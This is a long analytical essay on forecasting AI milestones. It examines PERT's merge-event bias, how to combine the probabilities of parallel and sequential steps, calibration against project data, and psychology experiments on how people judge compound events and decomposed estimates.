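Suppose an AI milestone needs several steps that people work on at the same time, each taking 10 years on average with a standard deviation of 4 years. PERT would put the milestone 10 years away no matter how many steps there were.

| Steps | Correlation | Average time until all finish | Chance that all finish within 10 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | – | 10.0 years | 50% |
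| 2 | 0 | 12.3 years | 25% |
| 2 | 0.8 | 11.0 years | 40% |
| 10 | 0 | 16.2 years | 0.1% |
| 10 | 0.5 | 14.4 years | 9% |
| 10 | 0.8 | 12.8 years | 23% |

The bias is much smaller when one step will probably take longer than the rest. Clark (1961), in *The Greatest of a Finite Set of Random Variables*, gave formulas for the later of any two normal times, including correlated ones, and approximations for larger groups. If the averages are μ₁ and μ₂ and the difference between the two times has standard deviation d, then

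expected latest finish = μ₁Φ(k) + μ₂(1 − Φ(k)) + dφ(k), where k = (μ₁ − μ₂)/d

Here Φ(k) is the probability that the first task finishes last, and φ(k) is the height of the standard bell curve at k. For the AI architect, suppose the algorithm takes 3 years on average with a standard deviation of 1.5, and the computing power takes 2 years with a standard deviation of 1. If the two times are independent, the algorithm finishes last 71% of the time, and the formula gives an average of 3.3 years for both to finish. PERT's answer of 3 years is about four months too early.

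The Navy's team knew about the bias from the start. They calculated that two parallel tasks, each expected to take a year with a standard deviation of a month, would take about twelve and a half months on average to both finish. PERT left out the extra half month. They feared that the bias might reach a couple of months, though this was a very rough guess. They accepted it because correcting for it properly in a large network was too much work for the computer they wanted to use.

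Fulkerson, a mathematician at the RAND Corporation, published a method in *Expected Critical Path Lengths in PERT Networks* (1962) that never gives a worse estimate than PERT's and usually gives a much better one. At each event, the method averages the latest finish over the possible times of all the tasks leading into that event, whereas PERT first reduces each task to its average time. The resulting estimate can still be too early, as can both of the improved estimates proposed five years later in *On the Expected Duration of PERT Type Networks*. Möhring quotes Fulkerson's complaint that PERT's popularity was little evidence of its usefulness, because of the "hard-sell advertising and exaggerated claims" surrounding it.

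MacCrimmon and Ryavec estimated the errors caused by PERT's assumptions in *An Analytical Study of the PERT Assumptions* (1964). According to Sullivan and Hayya's *Alternatives to PERT for stochastic network analysis* (1978), these errors could reach 33% for the average time and 17% for the standard deviation in extreme cases, but would be below 5% or 10% in more realistic ones. Ballesteros-Pérez summarizes the likely errors as 15–30% for both. These figures seem to concern the estimates for individual tasks, where errors partly cancel out across a project. Merge-event bias can't cancel out, because it always acts in the same direction. MacCrimmon and Ryavec found that it makes PERT's date for the whole project too early unless one path is clearly longer than the others.

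The worst example comes from Hartley and Wortham's *A Statistical Theory for PERT Critical Path Analysis* (1966), which showed how to calculate completion times without the bias. Sullivan and Hayya say that PERT's estimate in this example was too low by 172%. A time estimate can't be more than 100% below the true value, so they presumably mean that the true average was 2.7 times PERT's figure.

Most specialists now recommend simulation. Van Slyke (1963), in *Monte Carlo Methods and the PERT Problem*, proposed drawing a random time for every task, finding the longest path through the network, and repeating this thousands of times. The average result is free of merge-event bias. The simulation also shows how often each task lies on the longest path, so managers are less likely to concentrate on one critical path while another chain delays the project. Sandberg's forecast of brain emulation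 avoided the bias in the same way, by taking the latest of three dates in each random scenario.

Hulett (2000), in *Project schedule risk analysis*, simulated a small project of five consecutive tasks and a larger one made of three identical copies of it, all of which had to finish. For a single copy, the most likely task times added up to 17 days and the average times to 21. In the simulation, the larger project took an average of 24 days. Each copy had about a 45% chance of finishing within 21 days, but all three did so only about 10% of the time. A single copy had a 5% chance of finishing within 17 days, and the larger project almost never did so in 5,000 simulated runs.

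*PERT Completion Times Revisited* used simulation to check examples from two respected textbooks and found errors large enough to cast serious doubt on PERT's estimates. Despite such criticisms, almost all project management courses still teach the classic version of PERT, and software packages still include it, according to Goman and Pecerska (2020) in *Merge Event Bias in Project Evaluation Techniques*.

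### Multiplying the chances of parallel steps

If parallel steps are independent, the probability that all of them are done by a given date is the product of their separate probabilities:

P(all done by t) = P(step 1 done by t) × P(step 2 done by t) × …

The US Government Accountability Office (GAO), which audits federal programmes, teaches this calculation to project managers. In an example from GAO's *Merge Bias and Schedule Underestimation*, electrical and plumbing tests each have a 60% chance of finishing on time. The chance that both do is 36%, and if a third test with the same odds is added, the chance that all three do is 22%. The project would probably be late even though each test would probably finish on time.

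GAO also describes a ship that the US Coast Guard was buying in 2011. The schedule had 3,920 tasks remaining, and 57 of them led directly into the preliminary delivery, which was already five days behind. A review two months earlier had identified only one risk. Even if each of the 57 tasks had an independent 99% chance of finishing on time, there would be only a 56% chance that they all did.

These planners made their milestone look too near because they didn't multiply the probabilities of its steps. Forecasters who multiply the probabilities of correlated steps make a milestone look too distant. In the table above, each of the ten steps has a 50% chance of finishing within 10 years. A planner using PERT would also give the milestone a 50% chance by then, because PERT follows only one path. A forecaster who treated the steps as independent would give it 0.1%. If the correlation is 0.8,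 the correct probability is 23%, so the planner's estimate is about twice the correct figure and the forecaster's is more than 200 times too low.

Dependence between steps shrinks merge-event bias, but it also makes multiplying their probabilities misleading. If ten identical steps were perfectly correlated, they would all finish together, so PERT's date would be right and the probability of finishing by year 10 would be 50%. The six-step example with fast and slow worlds illustrated the problem with multiplication using probabilities alone.

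The correlation between the steps towards an AI milestone is hard to estimate. Investment affects several steps at once, but a missing scientific idea could delay one while the rest go ahead. In the example, lowering the correlation from 0.8 to 0.5 cuts the probability from 23% to 9%, so forecasters should try several values before they report a single figure. Van Slyke noted that simulation handles correlation very easily, although people still have to supply the correlations.

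### Steps that have to wait their turn

When one step can't begin until another has ended, multiplying can make a milestone look too near even if the steps are independent. Suppose an AI milestone needs two breakthroughs, and each takes 10 years on average once work on it begins. If a breakthrough is equally likely in every year of waiting, it has a 63% chance of arriving within 10 years. (The figure is above 50% because a few very long waits raise the average.)

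If people can work on both breakthroughs from today, the chance of having both within 10 years is 0.63 × 0.63, or 40%. If work on the second can start only after the first is achieved, both waits have to fit into the same 10 years, and the chance falls to 26% (1 − 2/e, where e is about 2.718).

The chain rule still works, but the conditional probability of the second breakthrough is lower than it looks. If the first arrives within 10 years, it takes 4.2 years on average, which leaves an average of 5.8 years for the second. The second's conditional probability is therefore 42% instead of 63%, and the chance of both is 0.63 × 0.42, or 26%. With three such breakthroughs in a row, multiplying the 63% chances together gives 25%, but the true chance is 8%.

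A forecaster can also make the reverse mistake and count the first wait twice. A forecaster who is asked how likely the second breakthrough is within 10 years might sensibly allow for the wait before work on it can start, and answer 26%. That is already the probability that both happen in time, since the second can't happen without the first. Multiplying it by the first breakthrough's 63% gives 17%, which makes the milestone look too far off. Forecasters therefore have to be clear, for each step, about when the period they are judging begins.

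Forecasters who add durations, as the AI 2027 team did with its gaps between levels of AI ability, don't have this problem, but they still need to add whole distributions of possible times rather than single best guesses.

### How PERT compares with finished projects

Merge-event bias follows from probability theory, but PERT's other assumptions need to be checked against real projects. Trietsch and Baker (2011), in *PERT 21*, found no evidence that anyone had successfully validated the method on field data, so they tested it on two groups of projects with records of both the estimated and actual time for every task.

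For each of the nine projects in the first group, Trietsch and Baker added up all the task times, as though the tasks ran one after another, and used PERT's assumptions to calculate a limit that the total should have a 90% chance of staying within. Eight of the nine totals exceeded their limits. Of the five projects in the second group, two had totals so short that, under PERT's assumptions, there was less than a 1% chance of a shorter one, and one had a total so long that there was less than a 1% chance of a longer one.

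Merge-event bias can't explain these results, because a simple sum of task times involves no merging. The main problem in the first group was that people had estimated most tasks too optimistically, as one would expect from the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own work will take. In the second group, the main problem was PERT's assumption that task times are independent.

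If task times were independent, overruns and early finishes would largely cancel out in a big project. For example, if a project has 100 consecutive tasks and the standard deviation of each is as large as its average, the standard deviation of the total is only 10% of the average total. Trietsch and Baker propose instead that every task time in a project is multiplied by a shared factor that varies between projects. If this factor has a standard deviation of 30%, the standard deviation of the total rises to about 32% of its average, and splitting the work into more tasks cannot bring it below 30%.

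A shared factor could slow every task in a project, which makes the steps correlated. It could also be one person estimating every task too optimistically, which makes the errors correlated. In both cases, a forecaster who assumes independence is too sure of the date. The Uncertain Future, a forecasting tool, has this problem, as its makers admitted.

Trietsch and Baker then calculated new 90% limits for the nine projects, using the other projects in the group as a record of past performance. This time, eight of the nine finished within their limits. The samples are small and Trietsch and Baker were testing their own method, but the change is too large to dismiss.

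Their correction is a form of calibration, adjusting new estimates according to how earlier ones turned out. They credit King (1971) with showing that ratios of actual to estimated times are useful for this. If past tasks took 1.4 times as long as people predicted, a new estimate of 10 months becomes 14. Baker and Trietsch (2019), in *Research Notes for Chapter 16*, point out that Malcolm and colleagues recommended a calibration programme in 1959. As far as they know, nobody using PERT ever followed the advice.

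Calibration ratios based on the finishing dates of whole projects already include the delays caused by merging, so correcting for merge-event bias as well would count those delays twice. Project records can also overstate how long work took. In one house-building project, an implausible number of tasks were recorded as taking exactly the estimated time, apparently because people who finished early reported that they were on time. A correction based on such records can give a date that is too late.

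The field data also suggest that 4 years was a modest standard deviation for a 10-year step. Across the projects that Trietsch and Baker studied, the lowest ratio of standard deviation to average was about 0.37, and the median was about 1. The breakthroughs in the previous example also have a ratio of 1. If they are independent and each takes 10 years on average, two pursued in parallel would both be finished after an average of 15 years, and ten would take 29. An estimate of 10 years could therefore be much too short.

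GAO describes simulation as an accepted way to combine uncertain task times. Simulation removes merge-event bias, but it can't correct the estimates people put into it. Van Slyke thought collecting good data was at least as hard for simulation as for PERT, and Trietsch and Baker doubt the results of any simulation whose inputs have no sound basis.

### Applying this to AI research

Sullivan and Hayya point out that PERT assumes planners know every task in advance. The Polaris engineers had a reasonable idea of what a missile needed, such as a guidance system and an engine. Nobody has an equivalent list for transformative AI, and leaving out a required step makes transformative AI look closer than it is.

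Forecasters can build uncertainty about the number of prerequisite steps into their calculations, as Maresca (2025) does in *Strategic Wealth Accumulation Under Transformative AI Expectations*. Maresca models the arrival of transformative AI as a series of breakthroughs that differ in difficulty, with an unknown number needed. (Transformative AI here means AI that replaces all human labour at once and greatly speeds up economic growth.) Maresca chose its settings to match existing forecasts, so the model is not independent evidence about when transformative AI will arrive.

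Suppose a milestone needs either one breakthrough or five, with equal probability, and each breakthrough takes 5 years on average and has to wait for the one before. The chance of reaching the milestone within 10 years is 86% if it needs one breakthrough and 5% if it needs five, so overall it is 46%. A forecaster who assumed three breakthroughs, the average number, would get 32% and make AI look too far off. Over 25 years, the same assumption overestimates the chance, giving 88% when the correct probability is 78%.

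Some research tasks also fail completely. The Navy's team told engineers to leave unforeseeable disasters out of their pessimistic time estimates. These included the failure of any research project that every expert had expected to succeed. That may be acceptable for a missile component with a known substitute, but a step towards AI might never succeed, and then it has no meaningful average completion time. Leaving out the chance of failure makes the milestone look too near. A forecaster can include it by estimating the probability that the step ever happens, as well as a range of dates.

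The bias from merging reverses when there are alternative routes. The Navy's team noted that if people pursue several options at once and drop the rest when one works, planners should take the shortest time instead of the longest. Suppose two independent routes to an AI milestone each take 10 years on average, with a standard deviation of 4. The first success comes after 7.7 years on average, or 3.8 years with ten such routes. A forecaster who gives the average time for the most promising route therefore predicts the milestone too late. Correlation weakens this effect, as it does for steps that must all finish. If the ten routes have a correlation of 0.8, the first success comes after 7.2 years on average.

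Real research combines steps that must all finish with steps that have several alternatives, only one of which must succeed. A company may need both an algorithm and enough computing power, but have several possible algorithms to try. Later versions of PERT can represent this, including one called GERT that Baker and Trietsch describe. In GERT, an event can happen as soon as the first of several tasks is finished, and a failed test can send work back to an earlier stage. Forecasters could build a similar simulation for AI, although they would have to guess most of the probabilities.

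Calibration is harder to apply to AI forecasts because nobody has a record of how long earlier transformative AI projects took compared with their estimates. The Navy's team warned that research and development offers little past experience for scheduling. Forecasters can still compare predicted and actual dates for smaller steps in AI. Those steps may turn out to have taken less time than predicted, in which case the correction would move the milestone's forecast date earlier.

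Forecasters can also use how long the first few steps took to revise their estimates for the rest. If the early steps take half as long as predicted and the later ones depend on the same researchers, funding and methods, forecasters should shorten the later estimates too. How much they should shorten them depends on whether the cause of the early speed-up also affects the later steps. A fall in the price of computing, for example, might speed up several steps but not one that needs a new idea.

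## Experiments on how people judge compound events

Psychologists have for decades asked people to judge how likely compound events are, meaning events made up of several simpler ones. People who directly estimate the chance of a whole chain usually overestimate it, which would make an AI milestone look too near. The multiple-stage fallacy makes a milestone look too far off, so the two findings seem to contradict each other.

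### Bets on seven draws in a row

In *On the subjective probability of compound events* (1973), Bar-Hillel asked people to choose between a bet on a single event and a bet on a series of events. The psychologists Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman describe three of these bets in *Judgment under Uncertainty* (1974). All three involved drawing marbles from a bag and putting each one back before the next draw.

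| Share of red marbles in the bag | To win, a player must draw | Chance of winning |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | red in a single draw | 50% |
| 90% | red seven times in a row | 48% (0.9⁷) |
| 10% | red at least once in seven draws | 52% (1 − 0.9⁷) |

Most people preferred to bet on seven reds in a row over the single draw, and on the single draw over at least one red in seven, choosing the less likely bet both times.

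The chances were so close that a wrong choice barely reduced the chance of winning. The choices also don't show how large the error was, since someone who prefers the 48% bet might think its chance of winning is 51% or 80%. Anyone who simply preferred the bag with more red marbles would also have made exactly these choices.

Tversky and Kahneman similarly argue that people start from a number they already have and adjust it too little, which they call anchoring. In the seven-draw bets, people start from the chance of success on one draw, and they don't go far enough down from 90% or up from 10%.

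The same thing happens when people start a calculation and guess the rest. Tversky and Kahneman gave high school students five seconds to estimate 8 × 7 × 6 × 5 × 4 × 3 × 2 × 1, which equals 40,320. The median estimate was 2,250. Students who saw the same numbers in ascending order gave a median of 512, presumably because their first few multiplications produced smaller numbers.

Tversky and Kahneman applied this to planning. Developing a new product takes a series of successful steps, so people who anchor on the chance of a typical step are too optimistic about finishing on time, or at all. A nuclear reactor can fail if any of its many components fails, so people who anchor on a single component underestimate the danger. Likewise, a forecaster who reads a list and judges the whole by feel will probably put an AI milestone too near if the list contains ten likely steps that are all required,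 and too far off if it contains ten unlikely alternative routes.

### When a longer story seems more likely

Two events can't be more likely to happen together than either is to happen at all. Tversky and Kahneman showed in *Extensional Versus Intuitive Reasoning* (1983) that people often judge otherwise, an error they named the conjunction fallacy. In their best-known problem, Linda is 31, outspoken and bright, and as a student she cared deeply about discrimination. Tversky and Kahneman asked 142 students whether she was more likely to be a bank teller, or a bank teller who is active in the feminist movement. 85% chose the second, which fits her description better, although every feminist bank teller is also a bank teller.

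They also tested forecasts. Their participants included 115 people at a forecasting congress in Istanbul in July 1982, most of them professional analysts, and 245 Canadian students. Each person estimated either the chance of an outcome in 1983 or the chance of the same outcome together with a possible cause. The table gives the geometric means of their estimates.

| Who answered | Outcome | Outcome alone | Added cause | Outcome with cause |
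|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forecasters | The US and the Soviet Union suspend diplomatic relations | 0.14% | Russia invades Poland | 0.47% |
| Forecasters | US oil consumption falls by 30% | 0.22% | Oil prices rise dramatically | 0.36% |
| Students | A flood in North America drowns over 1,000 people | 2.2% | An earthquake in California causes it | 3.1% |

The forecasters rated the invasion and the diplomatic break together as more than three times as likely as the break alone. No forecaster contradicted themselves, because each saw only one version. Those who saw only the short version may not have thought of an invasion, so perhaps their average of 0.14% was too low, rather than the other group's 0.47% too high. The oil result fits this reading, since a large fall in consumption already brings a price rise to mind, and the gap there was smaller. The two averages are inconsistent, but the experiment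 can't establish which is wrong. In AI forecasting, people could expect a milestone too soon after reading a detailed scenario, or too late if they overlook a plausible route when answering a bare question.

Tversky and Kahneman suspected that people find it easier to judge how likely an effect is given its cause than how likely both are together, and that the higher conditional probability raises their estimate of the joint one. In a question about a health survey, students who committed the conjunction fallacy estimated on average that 45% of the men were both over 55 and had had a heart attack. Other students estimated on average that 59% of the men over 55 had had one. The first group had therefore not simply answered the conditional question, but it may have influenced their estimates. The chance of the tenth step given the other nine could similarly influence someone estimating the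 chance that all ten steps towards AI happen.

### Objections to the wording

Critics argued that people had misunderstood the questions. Next to the longer description, "bank teller" might seem to mean a bank teller who is not a feminist, so Tversky and Kahneman changed it to a bank teller "whether or not she is active in the feminist movement". Even then, 57% rated the longer description as more likely. Tversky and Kahneman also asked practising physicians to rank a patient's possible symptoms. On average, 91% ranked an unusual symptom combined with a typical one above the unusual symptom alone. Afterwards, 60 out of 62 said they had not taken a single listed symptom to mean the patient had no others.

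Another possible explanation was that people use the word "probability" loosely. Tversky and Kahneman avoided the word by offering students $25 if a sequence they chose appeared in 20 rolls of a die with four green faces and two red ones. One option was red-green-red-red-red, and another was the same sequence with an extra green at the start. The longer sequence can't appear without the shorter one, but 65% of those playing for real money chose the longer one.

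Over 80% of people committed the fallacy in the Linda experiment, but later experiments found a smaller effect. *Surprisingly Rational* (2012), by Costello and Watts, reports that the rate is usually between 10% and 50% when researchers use bets with unambiguous wording, or offer "bank teller and not a feminist" as a separate option. Costello and Watts also tested the objection that the rules of probability don't apply to one-off events. They analysed 83 people's answers about the weather in Ireland on a randomly chosen day, which is a repeatable event, and found the fallacy in 49% of the answers.

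Small changes to a question can make the conjunction fallacy much less common. In the health survey, 65% of students committed it when they estimated percentages. This fell to 31% when they first estimated the share of men over 55, to 25% when the question was about 100 men instead of percentages, and to 11% with both changes. Asking about the parts before the whole, as forecasters do when they list steps, seems to make people's answers more consistent.

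Training in statistics helped mainly when the comparison was obvious. In a version of the Linda problem with an obvious comparison, 36% of graduate students who had taken several statistics courses committed the fallacy. When the two descriptions appeared in a longer list, 85% of doctoral students in decision science committed it. The 85% from the original experiment doesn't reliably indicate how often people make this error elsewhere, but misunderstood wording doesn't fully account for the error.

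### Averaging and noise

In a model by Nilsson and colleagues (2009), described by Costello and Watts, people estimate the chance that two events will both happen by averaging their separate chances, with more weight on the less likely event. Random error then moves the estimate up or down.

A weighted average of probabilities can never be lower than the smallest of them. If people averaged the probabilities of ten steps, each with a 90% chance, they would give the whole chain about a 90% chance. If the steps are independent, the true figure is about 35%. Averaging doesn't account for the number of steps, so it makes a milestone with many steps look much too likely.

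Averaging can't explain all of these errors, though. Tversky and Kahneman found that 58% of students thought a man was more likely to be over 55 and have had a heart attack than to have had a heart attack. When the question was about one man's age and an unrelated man's heart attack, the figure dropped to 29%, although the separate probabilities were unchanged. In a question about a runner, 48% ranked a combination of two results as more likely than either result alone, but an average can't be higher than both of the numbers averaged. Tversky and Kahneman did accept that averaging might explain some errors, particularly when people see the separate probabilities as numbers.

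Costello and Watts propose that people reason correctly but with noise. In their model, someone estimates a probability by recalling past cases and counting those in which the event happened. There is a small chance, d, of misreading each case. If the event happened in a share p of the cases, the person correctly counts (1 − d) of those and wrongly counts d of the rest:

average reported probability = (1 − d)p + d(1 − p) = (1 − 2d)p + d

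When d is 0.1, this is the same as moving each estimate one fifth of the way towards 50%, as in the earlier examples. Costello and Watts assume that people recall a combination of events the same way they recall a single event. The average direct estimate for a long chain therefore never drops below d, however unlikely the chain is, which makes the milestone look too near.

Costello and Watts tested the noise model using sums in which the noise should cancel out. In probability theory, the chance of A plus the chance of B equals the chance of "A and B" plus the chance of "A or B". In 83 people's answers about the weather, the two totals differed by an average of only 0.66 points on a 100-point scale. In a second experiment with 66 students, the difference was −3.9 points, and a similar sum came out at +3.8. This is weaker support than the first result, because the average was close to zero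 only when the two were pooled. However, students whose answers were noisier committed the conjunction fallacy more often, as the noise model predicts, whereas the model by Nilsson and colleagues predicts the opposite.

The noise model does worse on Bar-Hillel's bets. With d at 0.1, people would on average put the 48% bet at 48.3% and the even bet at 50%, so slightly fewer than half should prefer the 48% bet, but most people did. They knew what was in the bags and had no past cases to recall, so perhaps people average or anchor when they see numbers and make noisy estimates when they rely on memory. AI forecasters use both numbers and memory.

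*Incoherent Probability Judgments in Large Language Models* (2024) describes a rival account, the Bayesian Sampler, in which people combine a few recalled or imagined cases with a prior expectation. Suppose someone recalls eight cases and adds one imagined success and one imagined failure. The average estimate is then (8p + 1)/10, the same as the noise model gives with d at 0.1. This adjustment is sensible for a single estimate based on little evidence, but a forecaster who multiplies ten such estimates applies it ten times. The paper reports similar patterns in the language models it tested, so asking a language model for the probabilities may not avoid the problem.

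### Supposing that a step has happened

The noise model covers simple probabilities, but a forecast made by multiplying steps' probabilities also depends on how well people estimate the probability of each step given that the earlier ones have succeeded.

People often respond too weakly even to real evidence. The psychologists Ward Edwards and Lawrence Phillips studied this tendency, which researchers call conservatism, in the 1960s. In a typical problem given by Tversky and Kahneman, an urn holds red and white balls, two thirds of one colour and one third of the other, and someone draws 12 red balls and 8 white ones. If each colour was equally likely at first to be the more common one, the odds that it is red are now 16 to 1, because each red ball drawn doubles the odds and each white ball halves them. Most people give far less extreme odds in such problems.

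People respond even less to evidence they imagine than to evidence they see. In *Contingent Belief Updating* (2024), Aina, Amelio and Brütt had 450 people judge which of two bags a coloured ball came from. Some saw the ball before answering, and others answered for a colour that might come up. The researchers measured how strongly people responded with a number α. If the evidence favours one bag by 9 to 1, a person's odds are 9 to the power α, and someone who follows probability theory has an α of 1. The average α was 0.76 for people who saw the ball, which gives odds of 5.3 to 1, and 0.63 for those who imagined one colour, which gives odds of 4.0 to 1.

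In *Updating*, Zhao, Crupi and colleagues (2012) ran a test closer to forecasting. Students estimated the chance that Bill Clinton had won or lost a particular state in the 1992 US presidential election. One group of 20 first watched the experimenter look up Clinton's result in another state. A second group only supposed that result, and a third heard nothing about another state. The first group estimated the chance that Clinton had the same result in both states, and their average answer was 64%. The average was 53% for the students who only supposed the other result and 51% for those with no information. Clinton's result was actually the same in 60% of the pairs of states.

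These results support Yudkowsky's claim that people update too little on success they have only imagined, but leave the size of the effect very uncertain. In the earlier example with fast and slow worlds, the true chance of all six steps is 26.6%. If a forecaster responds to each imagined success with an α of 0.63, the product is about 23%, a small error. In the election experiment, the average moved only 2 points when people supposed a result, compared with 13 when they learned it. A forecaster who moves each later step only 2/13 of the way from 50% to its correct value gets a product of 2.7%, close to the 1.6% from ignoring the earlier steps entirely.

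The larger effect comes from small groups, and the difference between 53% and 51% could easily be chance. Zhao and colleagues also ran two experiments with decks of cards. Students who supposed what was on one half of a card were less accurate about the other half than students who saw the first half. In one experiment, the students who supposed also gave more extreme answers. Supposing therefore seems to make people less accurate, but it doesn't always pull their answers towards the middle.

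Conservatism isn't universal either. *Belief updating* reports an experiment on financial outcomes in which average responses were close to what probability theory requires, although individuals varied a lot. People can also overreact. Tversky and Kahneman told students that a man came from a group of 70% engineers and 30% lawyers, and added a description that fitted both professions equally well. The students gave him a 50% chance of being an engineer, though the description gave them no reason to move from 70%. Similarly, a forecaster who vividly imagines an early breakthrough could give the later steps too high a probability and expect AI too soon.

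Aina and colleagues found that when people answered for both possible colours instead of one, their estimates were as accurate as if they had seen the ball, provided that the two colours were equally informative. When one colour was more informative than the other, answering for both gave no benefit. An AI forecaster could similarly consider what both the success and the failure of a step would imply, but the two will rarely be equally informative.

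### Why direct estimates and products err in opposite directions

A bias towards the middle of the probability scale usually raises a single, direct estimate of a long chain, because the whole chain is usually unlikely. When a forecaster instead multiplies estimates for each step, the steps are often likely events, so the same bias lowers each estimate and multiplying compounds the errors.

The table compares the two methods for ten steps. The noise columns use d = 0.1 and rest on the assumption that noise affects conditional probabilities the same way as simple ones. Costello and Watts do not claim this for their model.

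| True conditional chance of each step | True chance of all ten | Direct estimate by averaging | Direct estimate with noise | Product of ten noisy estimates |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 60% | 95% | 58% | 22% |
| 90% | 35% | 90% | 38% | 14% |
| 80% | 11% | 80% | 19% | 5% |
| 50% | 0.1% | 50% | 10% | 0.1% |

When each step is 80% likely, the same kind of noisy error makes the milestone look too near if a person estimates it directly and too far off if they multiply their estimates for the steps. When each step is 95% likely, the whole chain is more likely than not, so noise slightly lowers the direct estimate too. When each step is less than 50% likely, noise makes both answers too high.

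Tversky and Kahneman, reviewing earlier studies, report that people generally give two events a higher chance of both happening than the product of their own estimates for the first event and for the second given the first. An AI forecaster whose direct estimate for a milestone is higher than the product of their estimates for its steps is therefore showing a common pattern, and the gap alone is not enough to tell which number is closer to the truth.

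The form of the question also affects how extreme the estimates are. Tversky and Kahneman asked one group for values of 24 quantities, such as the distance from New Delhi to Peking, that they thought had a 10% chance of being too high or too low. The true answers fell beyond those values 24% of the time, so this group was overconfident. A second group saw typical values from the first and judged how likely the true answers were to fall beyond them. Their average estimate was 34% when the correct figure was 26%, so they were too cautious. Product forecasts usually ask the second kind of question, because the forecaster judges whether each step will happen by a fixed date. If people are equally cautious about steps towards AI, they would give a 66% chance to a step that has a 74% chance, and multiplying ten such estimates would give about a third of the correct probability.

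### From bags of marbles to AI experts

Bar-Hillel's participants chose by intuition, but they knew the exact chance of each draw, so multiplying would have given them the right answer. Someone forecasting an AI milestone can multiply on a computer and so avoid anchoring at that stage, but has to guess the chance of each step and may have the wrong list of steps. The bets show that people combine known probabilities badly, but they can't show whether multiplying an expert's guesses for each step gives a more accurate forecast than the same expert's direct estimate.

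Expertise in a subject doesn't seem to prevent these errors, since physicians and professional forecasters made them. But Tversky and Kahneman designed their problems to produce errors, and warned that the results don't show how common such errors are. The forecasters in Istanbul gave quick answers about the following year, whereas someone forecasting transformative AI may spend months on an estimate and revise it after criticism.

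Forecasters also cannot correct a product by using a value of d measured in the laboratory. The size of the error depends on d. In the example with ten steps at 90%, where the true chance is 35%, a d of 0.05 gives a product of 22% and a d of 0.2 gives 5%. Nobody has measured d for experts judging steps towards AI, and the amount of noise in students' guesses about Irish weather may be no guide to it.

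## Experiments on whether splitting a question improves the estimate

Researchers have tested decomposition by asking some people for a direct estimate and others for estimates of the parts, then comparing both results with the true value. Most of these tests concern quantities or working times, which are easier to check than probabilities. Whether decomposition should improve the estimate depends on how the errors in the parts combine.

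### How errors in the steps combine

Suppose a milestone needs ten steps, and a forecaster's probability for each is typically too high or too low by a factor of 1.35. A step with a true probability of 60% might be estimated at 81% or 44%. The natural logarithm of 1.35 is 0.3. Multiplying probabilities means adding their logarithms, so the errors in the logarithms also add.

If the ten errors are independent, some of them cancel, and the total grows only with the square root of the number of steps. It comes to 0.3 × √10, or 0.95, which leaves the product off by a factor of about 2.6. If the errors are fully correlated, nothing cancels. The total is then 0.3 × 10, or 3, and the product is off by a factor of about 20. For cases in between, let s be the typical log error of a step, n the number of steps and ρ the correlation between any two errors:

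typical log error of the product = s × √(n + n(n − 1)ρ)

A correlation of only 0.2 between the errors in the steps raises the typical error of the split estimate from a factor of 2.6 to a factor of 4.9. So a forecaster whose direct estimates are typically off by a factor of 4 would do better to split the question if the errors are independent, but not if they have this correlation.

Correlated errors can make a milestone look too near or too far off, depending on which way the forecaster leans. If ten steps each have a true conditional probability of 90%, the chance that all ten happen is 35%. An enthusiast who doubles the odds on every step puts each at about 95% and the milestone at 58%, while a sceptic who halves the odds puts each at about 82% and the milestone at 13%. The two forecasters differ by only about 13 percentage points on each step but by about 45 on the milestone.

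Correlated errors are different from correlated steps. Steps are correlated when something in the world affects several of them, such as investors who fund more than one, and correct conditional probabilities fully account for this. Correlated errors come from the forecaster, and using conditional probabilities doesn't remove them, because someone who is too optimistic about technology will be too optimistic when estimating those probabilities as well.

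Dependence between steps and correlation between the errors in their estimates can each occur without the other. Ten specialists who each estimate one step, assuming that the earlier ones have succeeded, might make independent errors even if all the steps rely on the same investors. One enthusiast estimating ten unrelated steps could make the same mistake about all of them. Assigning the steps to people with different outlooks therefore remedies correlated errors, but each person still has to estimate their step on the assumption that the earlier ones have succeeded.

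### Guessing large numbers

The first sizeable test of splitting looked very encouraging. In *The Use of the Decomposition Principle in Making Judgments*, Armstrong, Denniston and Gordon (1975) gave 151 American business students questions with known answers. About half answered directly, and the rest answered a series of smaller questions. For example, to estimate how many high school students dropped out in the United States in 1969, the second group estimated the country's population, the share of people in education, the share of those in high school, and the share of those who dropped out that year. Each share is conditional on the one before, so the calculation has the same form as a product forecast.

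Armstrong and his co-authors measured error by dividing the larger of the estimate and the truth by the smaller. A perfect answer has an error of 1, and an answer that is five times the truth or one fifth of it has an error of 5. In one group, the median error for American tobacco production was 103 among students who answered directly and 2.1 among those who answered in parts. In two other groups, which had different instructions, the median error fell from 18 to 7.4 and from 9.0 to 5.7 when students answered in parts. The benefit varied a lot, but splitting did worse in only one of 13 comparisons, with an error of 6.0 against 5.9 for direct answers.

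Splitting helped most on the questions that students found hardest, though the remaining errors could still be large. The hardest question was how many handwritten postcards Philadelphia schools had sent to a radio contest. The answer was 66.5 million. Splitting reduced the median error from 831 to 148 in one group and from 351 to 185 in another, but the estimates were still too far off to be useful. The 1975 paper misprinted the answer as 66.5 billion, and other papers cited that figure without questioning it.

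MacGregor and Armstrong (1994) tell this anecdote in *Judgmental Decomposition*. They suspected that splitting helps mainly because people have little feeling for such large numbers. They also warned about correlated errors. If two parts are each 20% too high, the product is 44% too high (1.2 × 1.2 = 1.44). Their experiment had 280 participants and ten questions, some with small answers and some with very large ones. The errors in the table are geometric means of the same ratio.

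| Quantity | True value | Error of direct estimates | Error of split estimates |
|---|---|---|---|
| Circumference of a 50-cent coin | 3.71 inches | 1.8 | 1.4 |
| US presidents so far | 41 | 1.2 | 1.4 |
| Argentine immigrants to the US per year | 2,800 | 4.9 | 46.8 |
| US bank failures in one year | 4,004 | 10.5 | 19.5 |
| Area of the US | 3.5 million square miles | 33.9 | 1.7 |
| Circulation of the magazine TV Guide | 16.9 million | 7.8 | 11.0 |
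| Athletic shoes made in the US per year | 23.4 million pairs | 20.0 | 15.9 |
| US car accidents per year | 24.1 million | 93.3 | 1.9 |
| Men's trousers made in the US per year | 124 million pairs | 17.4 | 10.0 |
| World wheat production per year | 4.2 billion bushels | 45.7 | 6.9 |

MacGregor and Armstrong concluded that splitting helps with very large numbers that people are unsure about, and is risky otherwise. The evidence for the benefit is stronger than the evidence for the harm. Splitting produced statistically significant improvements for three of the large quantities (area, accidents and wheat). Only two of the four small quantities showed significant differences, with splitting making estimates much worse for immigrants but better for the coin.

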